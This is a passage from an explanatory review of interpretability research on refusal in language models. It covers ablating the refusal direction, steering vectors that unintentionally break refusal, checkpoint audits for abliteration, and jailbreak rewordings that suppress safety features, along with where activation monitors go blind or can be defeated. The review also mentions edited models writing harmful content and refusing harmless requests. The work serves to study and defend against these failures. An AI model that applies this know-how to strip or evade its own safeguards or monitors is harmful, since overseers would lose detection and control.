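Removing the refusal direction from Gemma3-27B had a larger effect than any of the tests above, raising detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. This comparison used half the usual injection strength because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths.

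Training a model to refuse may also teach it to deny having thoughts or internal states. Removing the refusal direction improved detection, but removing a random direction of matching size mostly did not, so the improvement does not come from damage in general. Training models on preference pairs that favor affirming internal states also raised detection, while false alarms stayed near zero. But the benefit of removing refusal varied widely across five models. The largest gain in detection minus false alarms was 58.2 percentage points in Gemma3-27B and 14.6 in OLMo-3.1-32B.

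Removing the refusal direction left the gates intact and working much as before, so the direction suppresses the same answer through a separate mechanism. It evidently suppresses more than harmful replies. This evidence does not establish that it suppresses answers in general, because denying an inner state resembles declining a request, and training may have taught the model to do both in similar ways. A developer who checks the refusal direction only on harmful prompts could still miss other effects of losing it.

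Some of those effects look like improvements, since the altered model reported its own state more accurately. But if only one prompt in 100 contained an injection, about 92% of the model's reports of an injection would be false.

Another way of turning off the default "No" had a clearer downside. The researchers trained a single vector that suppressed the top gate and raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points, with no false alarms. But the model also became less open about its reasoning. When a hint changed its answer to a multiple-choice question, it mentioned the hint 21.5% of the time, down from 37.5%.

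### Why silent features drop out of the picture

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method behind the Haiku graphs and name its blind spot themselves. The strength of the arrow from one feature to another is

arrow = (activity of the source feature) × (weight between the two)

A silent source feature has zero activity, so all its arrows are zero. The graph also leaves out silent targets. A "can't answer" feature silenced by the name Michael Jordan is therefore missing from the graph for "Basketball", even though the answer depends on its silence. The features that suppress it can also be missing. If a known-entity feature influenced the answer only by suppressing a silent feature, it would have no path to the output in the graph, and the step that prunes unimportant features would remove it.

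Researchers can add a silent feature by hand if they already suspect that it matters. Finding one without knowing which feature to suspect is much harder, because all but about a hundred of the tens of millions of features are silent at each token. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* estimates that roughly 99% of features are silent across a whole prompt and notes that these features contribute nothing to a probe or a steering vector either.

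Anthropic's team got around this by comparing prompts. The "can't answer" features are active for Batkin, so the researchers knew to look for them with Jordan. The injection experiment allows a similar comparison because the same question can be run with and without the added vector. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest searching for features that are "one ablation away" from being active, meaning that turning off a single other feature would switch them on.

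Analyzing the weights between features, rather than their activity on one prompt, can still miss suppression. Many of those weights are interference with no useful role, and a natural way to filter them out is to keep only pairs of features that are active together. That would discard the strongest cases of suppression, in which one feature consistently stops another from activating.

Silence also hides its own cause. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, studied this in networks that recognize images. These networks use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Invented numbers show what this removes:

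| Feature | Excitation | Inhibition | Total | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undriven | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Suppressed | 6 | 7 | −1 | 0 |

The outputs and the totals are identical. Only the separate sums of excitation and inhibition show that something is suppressing the second feature.

Hamblin and colleagues argue that the images that push a feature furthest below zero are misleading for studying inhibition, because ReLU discards how far below zero a feature is. In the first layer of one network, these images looked like color-reversed versions of the images that excite the feature. In later layers the relationship seemed arbitrary, and people in an experiment could not learn to predict it. The researchers instead chose "tense" images, which strongly excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. A banana detector, for example, needs some inhibition to avoid responding to a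 duck's bill.

Tension can also be misleading, because some inhibition exists only to cancel interference between unrelated features. This interference arises because a network often represents more features than it has dimensions. Hamblin and colleagues trained tiny networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers. With 12 hidden neurons, each input affected only its own output. With fewer neurons, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. High excitation and high inhibition together are therefore a reason to investigate a silent feature, but they don't prove that it would have done anything relevant.

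### Where the comparison with the brain fails

In the brain circuits described earlier, a cell's type largely determines whether it excites or inhibits other cells, but features in a language model have no such types. The weight between two features depends on how well the vector that one writes matches the vector that the other reads, and it can be positive for one target and negative for another. The same feature can therefore promote an answer and suppress a refusal. Because whether a feature is inhibitory depends on the target, a developer can't just list a model's inhibitory features and watch only those.

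Most features are also silent by default, unlike nigra cells. The "can't answer" features and the gates are closer to nigra cells, but only in certain settings. "Can't answer" features are on by default in chats, and the top gate is strongly active when someone asks about an injected thought but none was injected. Outside those settings, their silence is very little evidence of anything.

Timing also differs. A recording can show a nigra cell pausing, but a model computes each feature once per token, with excitation and inhibition added in the same sum. A fully suppressed feature never switches on at that token, so there is no pause to detect.

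Finally, unlike a neuron, a feature depends partly on the dictionary that researchers train to find it. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because the dictionary had split the role among narrower features, and larger dictionaries seemed to split it further. Likewise, a refusal feature could be silent on a harmful request because a narrower feature covers that topic, and the model would still refuse. An alarm tied to the first feature would then be false, so a monitor would need to check related features before treating the silence as a fault.

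## When refusal is removed from the model

Claude's "can't answer" features are inactive for some questions and active for others. A safeguard can also be missing on every prompt if someone has edited the model's weights or is changing its activations as it runs. Refusal is the best-studied case. Researchers have found a direction whose removal stops many chat models from refusing, and they have begun to measure what a monitor could still read afterward.

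### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on harmful and harmless requests, recorded the residual stream between the end of the request and the start of the reply, and averaged it over each group. Subtracting one average from the other gives a vector:

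r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

The direction of r represents how the two groups differ, and its length measures how far apart they are. The subtraction gives a slightly different vector at each layer and position, so the researchers kept the one with the strongest effect on refusal and the least effect on everything else. Although the vector was computed from the difference between two kinds of request, it is called the "refusal direction" because of its effect on the reply.

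Removing the direction means subtracting whatever part of an activation lies along it. If r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1, an activation x becomes

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

If an activation has only two numbers, x = (5, 0), and the direction is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), then the activation lies 3 units along r̂. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (3.2, −2.4), which lies 0 units along r̂. The part of the activation at right angles to r̂ stays the same.

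Arditi and colleagues tested whether refusal depends on the direction by removing it while the models responded to 100 harmful requests. The models had refused nearly all of these requests before the change, but with the direction removed they refused far fewer and often gave harmful answers. Llama-3 8B, for example, wrote a defamatory article about a president that it had previously declined to write. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Because a reply without those phrases can still be harmless, they also used a separate safety classifier to check whether the replies were harmful.

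They then tested whether the direction r is enough to cause refusal, by adding it to the models' activations on 100 harmless requests. The models began to refuse these too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to give the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

The refusal direction passes both tests, whereas the brain's omnipause neurons fail the first.

### More than one direction

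These tests show that refusal depends heavily on one direction, but other directions may matter too. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found more of them by searching for vectors with three effects instead of averaging activations. Removing the vector had to make the model answer harmful requests and leave ordinary answers unchanged, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests.

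Researchers found cones of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone is the set of all mixtures of a few basic directions with no negative weights. Removing a direction from the model worked less reliably when the direction came from a higher-dimensional cone. Larger Qwen models seemed to support more dimensions than smaller ones.

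Several perpendicular directions could still belong to a single mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by removing one refusal direction and measuring how strongly a perpendicular one appeared. In Gemma 2 2B, it became weaker in later layers, because each layer computes its output from a residual stream that the removal has already changed. They then searched for directions that can be removed without changing how strongly the others appear, and found several, each with some control over refusal. Removing a few of these together weakened refusal more than removing one.

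Not everyone accepts that these are separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they trained all the directions toward the same target replies. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites later work in which distinct refusal directions had nearly identical effects on behavior. "Abliteration" is the informal name for editing refusal out of a model.

Many parts of a model can also jointly produce a single direction. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, traced which attention heads write to the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B. The most important head accounted for 11.7% of the measured effect, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, none of the three directions tested could remove refusal while keeping the text coherent. The best turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers.

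Activity along one refusal direction is an imperfect predictor of whether a model will refuse. It may look normal even when another direction is damaged, and zero activity doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. When Reblitz-Richardson suppressed the refusal direction in OLMo in a more limited way than a full edit, the model refused 78 of 100 harmful requests, up from 62. It newly refused 33 requests and newly answered 17.

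### What remains after removal

Because r is the difference between harmful and harmless requests, it could combine the model's recognition of harm with its decision to refuse, which the toy model represented separately as h and p. If r did combine them, removing it would lower the harm reading along with the safeguard, and a monitor that relied on that reading would miss the harmful requests that the model now answers.

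Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from three models and compared several measurements before and after.

| Model | Refusal rate on harmful requests | Accuracy of a moral-content probe | Accuracy on moral judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 47.5% | 100% → 100% | 75% → 60.4% |

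The probe in the probe column detects whether a text has moral content. For example, the study contrasts a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist with one who merely waits for a light to change. Recognizing that a user wants help with a crime is a different task, so the probe's results do not establish that a monitor would keep working.

Reblitz-Richardson also trained a fresh probe on each altered model. The result shows that the information is still there, but it may have moved, so a probe trained before the edit might miss it. Because accuracy was 100% both times, the probe could not detect a partial loss. Moral and neutral texts could have moved much closer together without any being misclassified.

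Removing refusal lowered Llama's accuracy on 48 moral questions (last column) by about 15 percentage points, or seven questions, while removing random directions of the same size left it at about 75%. At half strength, the removal lowered accuracy by 8 points without changing the refusal rate, so the edit damages something besides refusal in Llama.

A swapping experiment suggests why the models differ. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of closely matched requests and copied activations from one into the other, which shifted both the model's refusal signal and its moral-judgment signal. In OLMo, copying only the moral part of the activations reproduced 66% of the effect on judgment but only about a quarter of the effect on refusal. OLMo's refusal signal seems to respond to a narrower sense that a request is harmful. In Llama, copying the moral part reproduced 79% of the effect on judgment and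 85% of the effect on refusal, so an edit to refusal is more likely to disturb moral judgment in Llama than in OLMo. The OLMo refusal figure comes from 42 pairs, and a related measure of the gap between judgment and refusal has a confidence interval that includes zero, so the contrast within OLMo is less certain than the percentages suggest.

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) directly measures whether a detector of harmful requests still works after refusal is removed, which none of the work above does. It tests two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 0.8 billion parameters, each in three versions: the base model, the chat model, and the chat model with refusal edited out.

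The detector learns only from safe requests. It takes the activations for 200 of them and finds c, the direction along which they vary most. For a new request with activation x, it computes the angle

θ = arccos(x · c / |x|)

where |x| is the length of x. The more unusual this angle is compared with the angles of the safe requests, the higher the score. The score ignores whether the angle is unusually large or unusually small, which turned out to be necessary because harmful requests had larger angles than safe ones in one model and smaller angles in the other.

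Editing out refusal barely changed the detector's performance. Its AUROC for distinguishing harmful requests from ordinary ones went from 0.950 to 0.952 in the larger model and from 0.942 to 0.937 in the smaller. The base models, which had no safety training, scored slightly higher, at 0.964 and 0.959. The detector therefore seems to rely on something the models learned before they learned to refuse. This fits with Reblitz-Richardson's finding that OLMo's refusal direction mostly forms after pretraining and has only a weak precursor in the base model.

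Llorente-Saguer fitted the detector separately to each version, so this result too shows mainly that the information that separates harmful from ordinary requests is still present after the edit. In the larger model, though, the average angle barely changed, going from 1.801 to 1.802 radians for harmful requests and from 1.178 to 1.175 for ordinary ones. A threshold set on the original would probably have worked on the edited version.

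A bigger concern is that the detector may be partly recognizing phrasing. The harmful requests came from a collection in which many share a sentence pattern, and their angles were about one-ninth as spread out as those of ordinary requests. Even on these easy examples, catching 90% of the harmful requests in the larger model would mean flagging about 10% of the ordinary ones, far above the 1% or less at which production monitors run.

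### A weaker signal can hide behind a high AUROC

Measurements on a larger model are less reassuring. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, measured how far apart harmful and harmless content lie in a model's activations, in units of their typical spread. The separation was 3.3 in a version of Llama-3.1-8B with refusal edited out of its weights, below 1.5 in versions without safety training, and 5.4 in a version fine-tuned to answer harmful requests.

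Monitors with these separations would perform very differently. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread, the separation determines both the AUROC and the recall at a given false-alarm rate.

| Separation | AUROC | Harmful inputs caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | above 0.999 | 99.9% |
| 3.3 | 0.990 | 83% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 20% |

Going from 5.4 to 3.3 barely changes the AUROC, but it raises the share of harmful inputs the monitor misses from one in a thousand to about one in six. These percentages are only illustrative, because real scores will not follow the curves exactly and the rows describe different models. But they show that a nearly unchanged AUROC, like the one Llorente-Saguer found, doesn't rule out a real loss at the thresholds that matter.

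The two studies also disagree about base models. Llorente-Saguer detected harmful requests slightly better before safety training, while Messenger found little separation between harmful and harmless requests without it. The studies used different models and measures, and Llorente-Saguer's uniformly phrased requests may have made the base models look better than they are. Until someone runs the same test on larger models with varied requests, the safest conclusion is that harm detection at least partly survives the removal of refusal, and that how much is lost depends on the model.

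### Which monitors go blind

A monitor that reads only the refusal direction goes completely blind, because the removal sets that reading to zero on every input. For any other linear probe, the formula for removal shows the immediate effect. With weights w, the part of the probe's score that comes from the activation changes to

w · x′ = w · x − (r̂ · x)(w · r̂)

The probe loses the part of its score that came from the refusal direction, r̂. A probe at right angles to r̂ loses nothing at first, but later layers may still change in the way Wollschläger and colleagues observed.

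Suppose a probe gives a harmful request a score of 4 and raises an alarm above 3. If 1.5 of that score comes from the refusal direction, removing the direction lowers the score to 2.5, and the probe raises no alarm. This could easily happen to a probe trained on an intact chat model, since such training tends to give protective features positive weights. A developer can check for the problem in advance by removing the refusal direction from a test copy of the model and measuring the probe's recall without retraining it.

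A classifier that reads the model's written replies is in a better position because it is a separate model, which the edit does not change. It also now has harmful text to detect, where before it had mostly refusals. Pairing it with a probe is useful here, as in ordinary use, because the two fail in different ways.

Llorente-Saguer's detector gives almost the same readings on the intact model and the altered one, so it still detects harmful requests after refusal is removed but can't detect the removal. The refusal direction in OLMo is among those along which activations vary least, so removing it changes the overall pattern of activity very little. To detect the removal, a monitor would have to measure activity along the refusal direction and compare it with the harm reading, as in the toy model. The separate measurements suggest that this comparison would work on some edited models, but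 they do not test it.

Fine-tuning can defeat even that comparison. In the fine-tuned model that Messenger examined, the refusal direction was still largely intact and harmful content still stood out clearly, but the protective signal no longer controlled the reply, and the model answered. The toy model answers when h − 2p is above zero. The plain request has h = 3 and p = 2, so the total is 3 − (2 × 2) = −1 and the model refuses. If fine-tuning leaves h and p unchanged but cuts the multiplier on p from 2 to 1, the total becomes 3 − (1 × 2) = 1 and the model answers. Because both readings are unchanged, an alarm for a missing signal would not fire, but an ordinary alarm on the harm reading still would.

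All these monitors need someone to run them, and a person who removes refusal from a downloaded model for private use has no reason to install one. The monitors are more useful to an operator who does not know that refusal is gone, such as a company that has deployed an altered model from a public site or accidentally weakened refusal in its own model.

### Losing refusal by accident

Developers sometimes steer a model by adding a fixed vector to its activations at each token, for example to make it write in another language or change its tone. Steering can seem safer than further training because it doesn't change the weights and developers can choose a vector with a readable label.

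In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how steering affects refusal when the vector has nothing to do with safety. Without steering, their models complied with none of the harmful requests. Steering with random vectors raised compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. In the largest test, which tried 1,000 random vectors on each of 100 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B complied 4.6% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-7B complied 3.8% of the time.

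The steering in that test was mild enough that Llama's accuracy on a broad knowledge exam fell by less than 1%. A developer who checked only whether the steered model was still useful would probably have missed the change. Another language model judged whether the replies were harmful and counted incoherent ones as safe. When people checked the replies it had judged harmful, they agreed 94% of the time, so most of the measured compliance was real.

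Vectors taken from sparse autoencoder features were no safer, and also produced an average rate of 4.6% in Llama. In one example, a feature for Portuguese made the model switch to Portuguese, as intended, but also answer a harmful request it had refused without steering. The features that most often broke refusal had harmless labels, such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options", so reading the labels would not help a developer choose a safe one.

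These averages can also mislead because a deployed product might use one vector for all its users, and that vector could be much better or worse than average. Compliance also varied by type of request. With random vectors, Llama complied with 13% of requests about fraud and deception but only 0.1% of those about economic harm. A developer who wants to steer a model should repeat the refusal tests with the chosen vector, on many kinds of harmful request.

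Checking whether the steering vector points against the refusal direction would take less compute, but it would not have worked in the case Korznikov and colleagues studied, because the harmful features were almost perpendicular to that direction. The researchers conclude that steering disrupts the way refusal forms in the earlier and middle layers. The work on independent directions suggests one way this could happen, since a change along one direction can weaken a perpendicular one in later layers. The angle between the vectors can't show whether activity along the refusal direction drops when a steered model gets a harmful request. If it does drop, a monitor that compares it with the harm reading might catch the failure. If it stays high and the model answers anyway, the case resembles the fine-tuned model above.

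### Comparing a stored model with a trusted copy

Unlike steering, a permanent edit changes the saved weights, so an auditor can look for it before anyone deploys the model. These audits are still useful because, as of November 2026, newer open models do not consistently resist having refusal removed. Young compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that the outcome depended on the pair, the method and the effort allowed.

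*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) compares a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) with a reference model, a trusted version from before the suspected change. The audit combines measurements of activations and weights.

The activation measurement starts with the gap between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction. For each of the middle layers, the auditor averages the activations on each kind of request, subtracts one average from the other and measures how much of the difference lies along the direction. The gap is the mean of these values. The activation gap ratio is then

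ρ = (gap in the checkpoint) / (gap in the reference model)

The auditor finds the refusal directions in the reference model and uses them for both the reference and the checkpoint. ρ is the checkpoint's gap divided by the reference's gap. If the reference has a gap of 8 and the checkpoint has a gap of 7.6, ρ is 0.95 and refusal looks intact. A checkpoint gap of 0.8 would give a ρ of 0.1, which suggests that someone has removed refusal. The auditor divides by the reference gap because the size of a normal gap varies between model families.

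The weight measurement begins by subtracting the checkpoint's weights from the reference model's. Mathematicians can break any such table of differences into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. The weight-difference energy is the share that belongs to the strongest pattern:

E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

where σ₁ is the largest singular value. Hurtado averages this share over selected weight tables in the middle layers. A change with strengths 9, 1 and 1 has an energy of 81/83, or 0.98. A change made of ten equally strong patterns has an energy of 0.1. Taking a single direction out of a model changes its weights in a very concentrated way, which pushes the energy toward 1. Ordinary training often spreads its changes more widely.

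The gap ratio is specific to refusal, but it measures only one direction per layer, so it can miss an edit that removes refusal along several directions. It can also miss changes in reasoning models, where the decision to refuse may form while the model writes out its reasoning, after the audit has taken its measurement. Both kinds of edit still tend to be concentrated, so the energy stays high.

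The energy responds to any concentrated change, whatever its purpose. Hurtado applied safety training to an altered model until it refused every harmful test request again, and the energy was still 1.0. In another test, removing a direction perpendicular to the main refusal direction also gave an energy of 1.0, although the model kept refusing. The gap ratio in that test was 0.99, which correctly indicated that the safeguard was intact.

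Hurtado combines the two by measuring each in standard deviations from its average over a group of checkpoints and adding them, with the sign of ρ reversed so that a smaller gap raises the total. The test set contained 57 publicly shared checkpoints with refusal removed and 37 with benign changes, such as ordinary fine-tuning or merging with another model.

| Measurement | Altered checkpoints caught, of 57 | Benign checkpoints flagged, of 37 | AUROC |
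|---|---|---|---|
| Activation gap ratio | 36 | 5 | 0.84 |
| Weight-difference energy | 51 | 8 | 0.90 |
| Both combined | 53 | 5 | 0.95 |

The combination missed four altered checkpoints, all ordinary cases of refusal removal rather than multi-direction edits or reasoning models. Two of the five false alarms came from the nine merged models in the set. The benign group contained no models with extra safety training, which the energy would tend to flag, so the false-alarm rate could be higher in practice.

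Hurtado also tested the threshold on each model family in turn, after setting it using only the other families. The audit caught 90% of the altered checkpoints and flagged 11% of the benign ones. On the same test, the gap ratio alone caught 83%, while Messenger's method caught 42% even with a trusted baseline. Both methods compare harmful with harmless inputs, so detection evidently depends heavily on how an auditor measures the difference.

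The audit may also catch some fine-tuned models that keep their refusal direction. In six Qwen models that Hurtado fine-tuned in ordinary ways, the energy stayed high even as they lost their refusals. Six models from one family are too few to establish how often this happens.

A flag from this audit is a reason to examine a model, not to reject it. If 100 of every 10,000 uploaded models had lost their refusals, then at the rates in the table the audit would correctly flag about 93 of them and falsely flag more than 1,300 others. A reviewer could settle most flags by giving the model harmful requests and reading its replies. The audit also requires a reference model whose origin the auditor can verify, and an owner can defeat it by training a model specifically to pass.

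## When a reworded request holds a safety feature down

Editing refusal out of a model requires access to its weights or activations. Most users have neither and can only reword their requests. If the model refuses the plain version of a request and answers the reworded one, the safeguard is still there, but the new wording has kept it from working. The wording may fail to activate the protective feature, or it may activate other features that suppress it.

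In October 2026, Swadesh Swain and Sanghamitra Dutta of the University of Maryland published *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, which argues that successful rewordings often work by suppressing safety features. If so, a monitor can look for the features that do the suppressing, because they are active.

### How one feature pushes another down

A transcoder feature has two vectors. The encoder vector determines what activates the feature: multiplying it with the residual stream gives the feature's input, and the feature is active if that input passes a threshold. The decoder vector is what the feature adds to the residual stream, in proportion to its activity. Features in later layers then read the result. The link from one feature to a later one has the weight

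w = (decoder vector of the source) · (encoder vector of the target)

If w is negative, the link is a negative edge, and activity in the source lowers the input to the target. Swain and Dutta count a feature as a suppressor on a given text if it is active there and its edge into the target is below −0.01.

Suppose the residual stream is (6, 0) and a protective feature has the encoder vector (0.5, 2) and a threshold of 1.5. The feature's input is 0.5 × 6 = 3, which is above the threshold, so it is active. Now suppose the new wording activates an earlier feature with the decoder vector (−1, 0), so the weight between the two features is −0.5. At an activity of 4, the earlier feature adds (−4, 0) to the residual stream, leaving (2, 0). The protective feature's input drops to 1, which is below the threshold, so it turns off.

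### A score for suppressed features

Swain and Dutta measure three things about each feature.

- **Encoder alignment** is the encoder vector multiplied with the residual stream, averaged over the text. They treat it as how strongly the input drives the feature.
- **Suppression strength** is the total push from the suppressors. Each one contributes the size of its negative weight times its average activity.
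- **Safety criticality** is the share of refused requests that the model answers when the researchers set the feature to zero.

In the example, alignment is 1 and suppression strength is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The residual stream already includes what the suppressors wrote, so alignment measures the drive that remains after suppression. Under the study's definition, a feature is suppressed when its alignment is positive and its suppressors are active, which can exclude strongly suppressed features. If the suppressor's activity rose from 4 to 8, alignment would fall to −1 and the feature would no longer qualify, even though the suppression had doubled. Adding alignment and suppression strength gives 3 in both cases, which is the drive the feature would have without the suppressor. Real models also rescale the residual stream between layers, so the sum would only be approximate, but it seems a better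 measure of drive than alignment alone.

The study combines the measurements into a score called the Counterfactual Activation Potential:

score = (standardized alignment) × (standardized suppression) × (criticality)

Standardizing means subtracting the average over the model's safety features and dividing by the standard deviation. The product is supposed to be high only when all three parts are high, but two negative numbers also have a positive product, so a feature that is below average on both alignment and suppression can score well. In Gemma-3-4B-IT, a chat model from Google, feature 763 in layer 28 scores −0.72 × −0.68 × 0.717 = 0.35. That makes it one of the model's ten highest-scoring features, even though its input drives it less than average and other features suppress it less than average.

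### Zeroing one feature at a time

The first experiment tested whether refusal depends on single features. Swain and Dutta ran about 86,000 prompts through each of five models, and another language model labeled the replies. They looked for features that were more active on refused harmful requests than on harmless ones and kept the 50 per model with the most consistent difference. They then set each of these features to zero on up to 100 refused requests where it had been active.

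Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the candidates turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer. One flip in up to 100 attempts is a low threshold, since steering with random vectors raised compliance by 1 to 13 percentage points in the experiments described earlier. The study also reports no comparison with zeroing random features. The larger effects are more convincing. The most critical feature in Gemma-3-4B-IT flipped 82.5% of refusals, and the ten highest-scoring features in Qwen3-8B, a larger chat model from Alibaba, flipped 22% to 54%.

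Two of the five models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, are base models, which have not learned to refuse. Gemma-2-2B's "refusals" are replies that go off topic or repeat the prompt. When instructed to disclose medical data about people in a breast cancer awareness marathon, the model wrote about when the event took place and who organized it. Zeroing a feature may change how such a reply goes off topic, but that is little evidence about refusal. Leaving out the base models doesn't change the 78% to 100% range or the 82.5% maximum, because both come from chat models.

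The search would also miss a protective feature that is suppressed nearly everywhere, because a feature had to be active on at least ten refused requests to become a candidate. The study uses "suppressed safety features" to mean features that work on plainly worded requests and may lose activity on others.

### The same request in different words

In the second experiment, the researchers took refused requests and had an automated system reword them until the model answered, keeping the underlying request the same. They then compared the activation and suppression strength of ten features in each of the three chat models before and after the rewording.

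| Model | Feature | Criticality | Change in activation | Suppression, relative to the refused version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | layer 27, no. 37712 | 0.65 | 59.6 → 11.9 (−80%) | 4.0 times |
| Qwen3-8B | layer 35, no. 133412 | 0.50 | 51.7 → 20.9 (−60%) | 3.2 times |
| Qwen3-8B | layer 31, no. 97078 | 0.54 | 44.1 → 19.9 (−55%) | 3.3 times |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | layer 28, no. 763 | 0.72 | −33% | 2.3 times |
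| Gemma-3-4B-IT | layer 33, no. 305 | 0.83 | +16% | 0.92 times |

Activation fell in 20 of the 30 features, and suppression rose in 19 of those 20. Suppression rose in only two of the ten features that became more active.

Even the most suppressed feature in the table kept a fifth of its activity, so an alarm that triggers only at zero would miss every case here, much as it would miss the partial pauses in the substantia nigra. Refusal in Gemma-3-4B-IT depends more on the feature in the last row than on any other the study tested. The rewordings made that feature slightly more active, so a developer who monitored it alone would have seen nothing wrong.

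Part of the fall in activation may come from how the researchers chose the prompts. They started with the refused requests on which each feature was most active. Extreme values tend to be less extreme when measured again, so some decline was likely with any rewording, successful or not. The rise in suppression could have the same cause, because requests with unusually high activation may also have unusually low suppression. The study doesn't include failed rewordings, which would have made a good comparison.

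Swain and Dutta report that these effects are largest in the highest-scoring features. Their comparison doesn't establish this for two of the three chat models, because it omits some of the top features. For Gemma-3-4B-IT, it omits the four highest-scoring features, including one that scored 9.8, and starts with feature 763, which scored 0.35. For Qwen3-1.7B, it omits the features ranked second to fourth.

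### Turning up the suppressors

The third experiment is the best evidence that suppression can cause a failure. The researchers kept the wording of refused requests the same and multiplied the activity of a feature's suppressors. Doubling it lowered the feature's activation by 24% on average and flipped 9% of refusals. At four times the normal activity, the figures were 35% and 18%, and at eight times they were 42% and 29%. Multiplying the activity of the same number of randomly chosen active features by eight lowered the feature's activation by 6% and flipped 5% of refusals.

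Successful rewordings increased the suppression of the most affected features by about two to four times, and at those strengths the intervention turned 9% to 18% of refusals into answers. Suppressing one feature to a realistic degree is therefore sometimes enough to get an answer, but usually not. The suppressors also have edges to many other features, some of which may support refusal, so some of the effect may not run through the targeted feature.

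Swain and Dutta set single features in Gemma-2-2B back to their activation on the refused version of a reworded request, and refusal returned in only 27 of 182 cases (15%). If suppressing a feature were the main reason that rewording works, restoring the feature should often have brought refusal back. Turning the suppressors down raised the target feature's activation but did not reliably restore refusal either. Swain and Dutta's explanation is that refusal needs several features at once, so restoring one is not enough even when losing one can break refusal.

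The 15% figure is a weak test of that explanation. Gemma-2-2B is a base model, and only three of the ten features were less active on the reworded prompts than on the refused versions. Restoring those three brought refusal back in 10%, 20% and 25% of cases. Judging by their averages over the prompt, the other seven were no more active on the refused version, so "restoring" them would have left them unchanged or lowered their activation.

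Larger repairs seem to work better. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) restored refusal by shifting the whole residual stream at the tokens just before the reply, which reversed part of the change that roleplay had caused. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies attacks that supply the opening words of the model's reply. It reports that inserting the model's own activations from a refusal reversed the attack in 74% of new cases. The models and attacks differ, but the results fit the idea that refusal is spread over many features.

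### The trace that suppression leaves

In the toy model, a monitor that used only the harm reading h and the protective feature p could not distinguish suppression from removal. A monitor that also used the suppression s could, because it could compute what p should be from the rule p = max(0, h − 1 − s).

| Case | h | s | Expected p | Actual p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature held down | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
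| Feature removed | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Softly worded request | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When suppressors hold the feature down, their activity explains why it is inactive and is itself a signal. If someone has removed the feature instead, there may be no active suppressor, and the only sign is the gap between the feature's expected and actual values. The softly worded request shows neither suppressor activity nor a gap.

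This makes suppression easier to detect than removal in principle, but the features that cause it aren't obvious warning signs. They may be ordinary features for a topic or writing style that are just as active in harmless texts. An attribution graph won't show them suppressing the protective feature either, because it leaves out inactive features and the edges into them. A monitor has to know which protective feature to check and then add up the inputs suppressing it.

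The base model's results suggest that rising suppression is a poor alarm on its own. In Gemma-2-2B, reworded prompts raised suppression for all ten features by 3.2 to 6.6 times, more than for most features in the chat models. Yet only three features lost activation. Some of the others gained a great deal, so whatever was driving them must have risen too. A base model hasn't been trained to refuse, so rewording has little refusal to overcome, and much of the increase could simply come from longer, more elaborate text. Swain and Dutta don't report testing this by measuring suppression on harmless requests reworded in the same way. Without that test, nobody can estimate the false-alarm rate.

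They trained a probe on the three measurements for 50 features. In Gemma-2-2B, it reached an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.668 for a probe on the raw activations of all active features and 0.546 for the refusal direction. In Qwen3-8B, the corresponding figures were 0.719, 0.421 and 0.453. But the test included only harmless prompts and harmful prompts that the model refused, so it does not show whether the probe would catch harmful requests that the model answered. Even on this easier task, an AUROC of 0.788 would mean catching only about 12% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, if the scores in both groups follow normal curves with equal spread.

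Suppression also contributed less to that probe than alignment did, with average weights of 0.147 and 0.255. Criticality contributed nothing, because it is a fixed number for each feature and can't distinguish one prompt from another. The probe may therefore be mostly another measure of harm.

The amount of computation required is a further obstacle. The transcoders for Qwen3-8B have 163,840 features in each of 36 layers. Their encoder vectors contain about 24 billion numbers, three times as many as the model itself, so computing every feature at every token would take roughly three times as much computation as running the model, whereas production probes add almost none. A monitor could compute only a few protective features and their known suppressors, but new wording might activate other suppressors.

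### Held down, or never driven?

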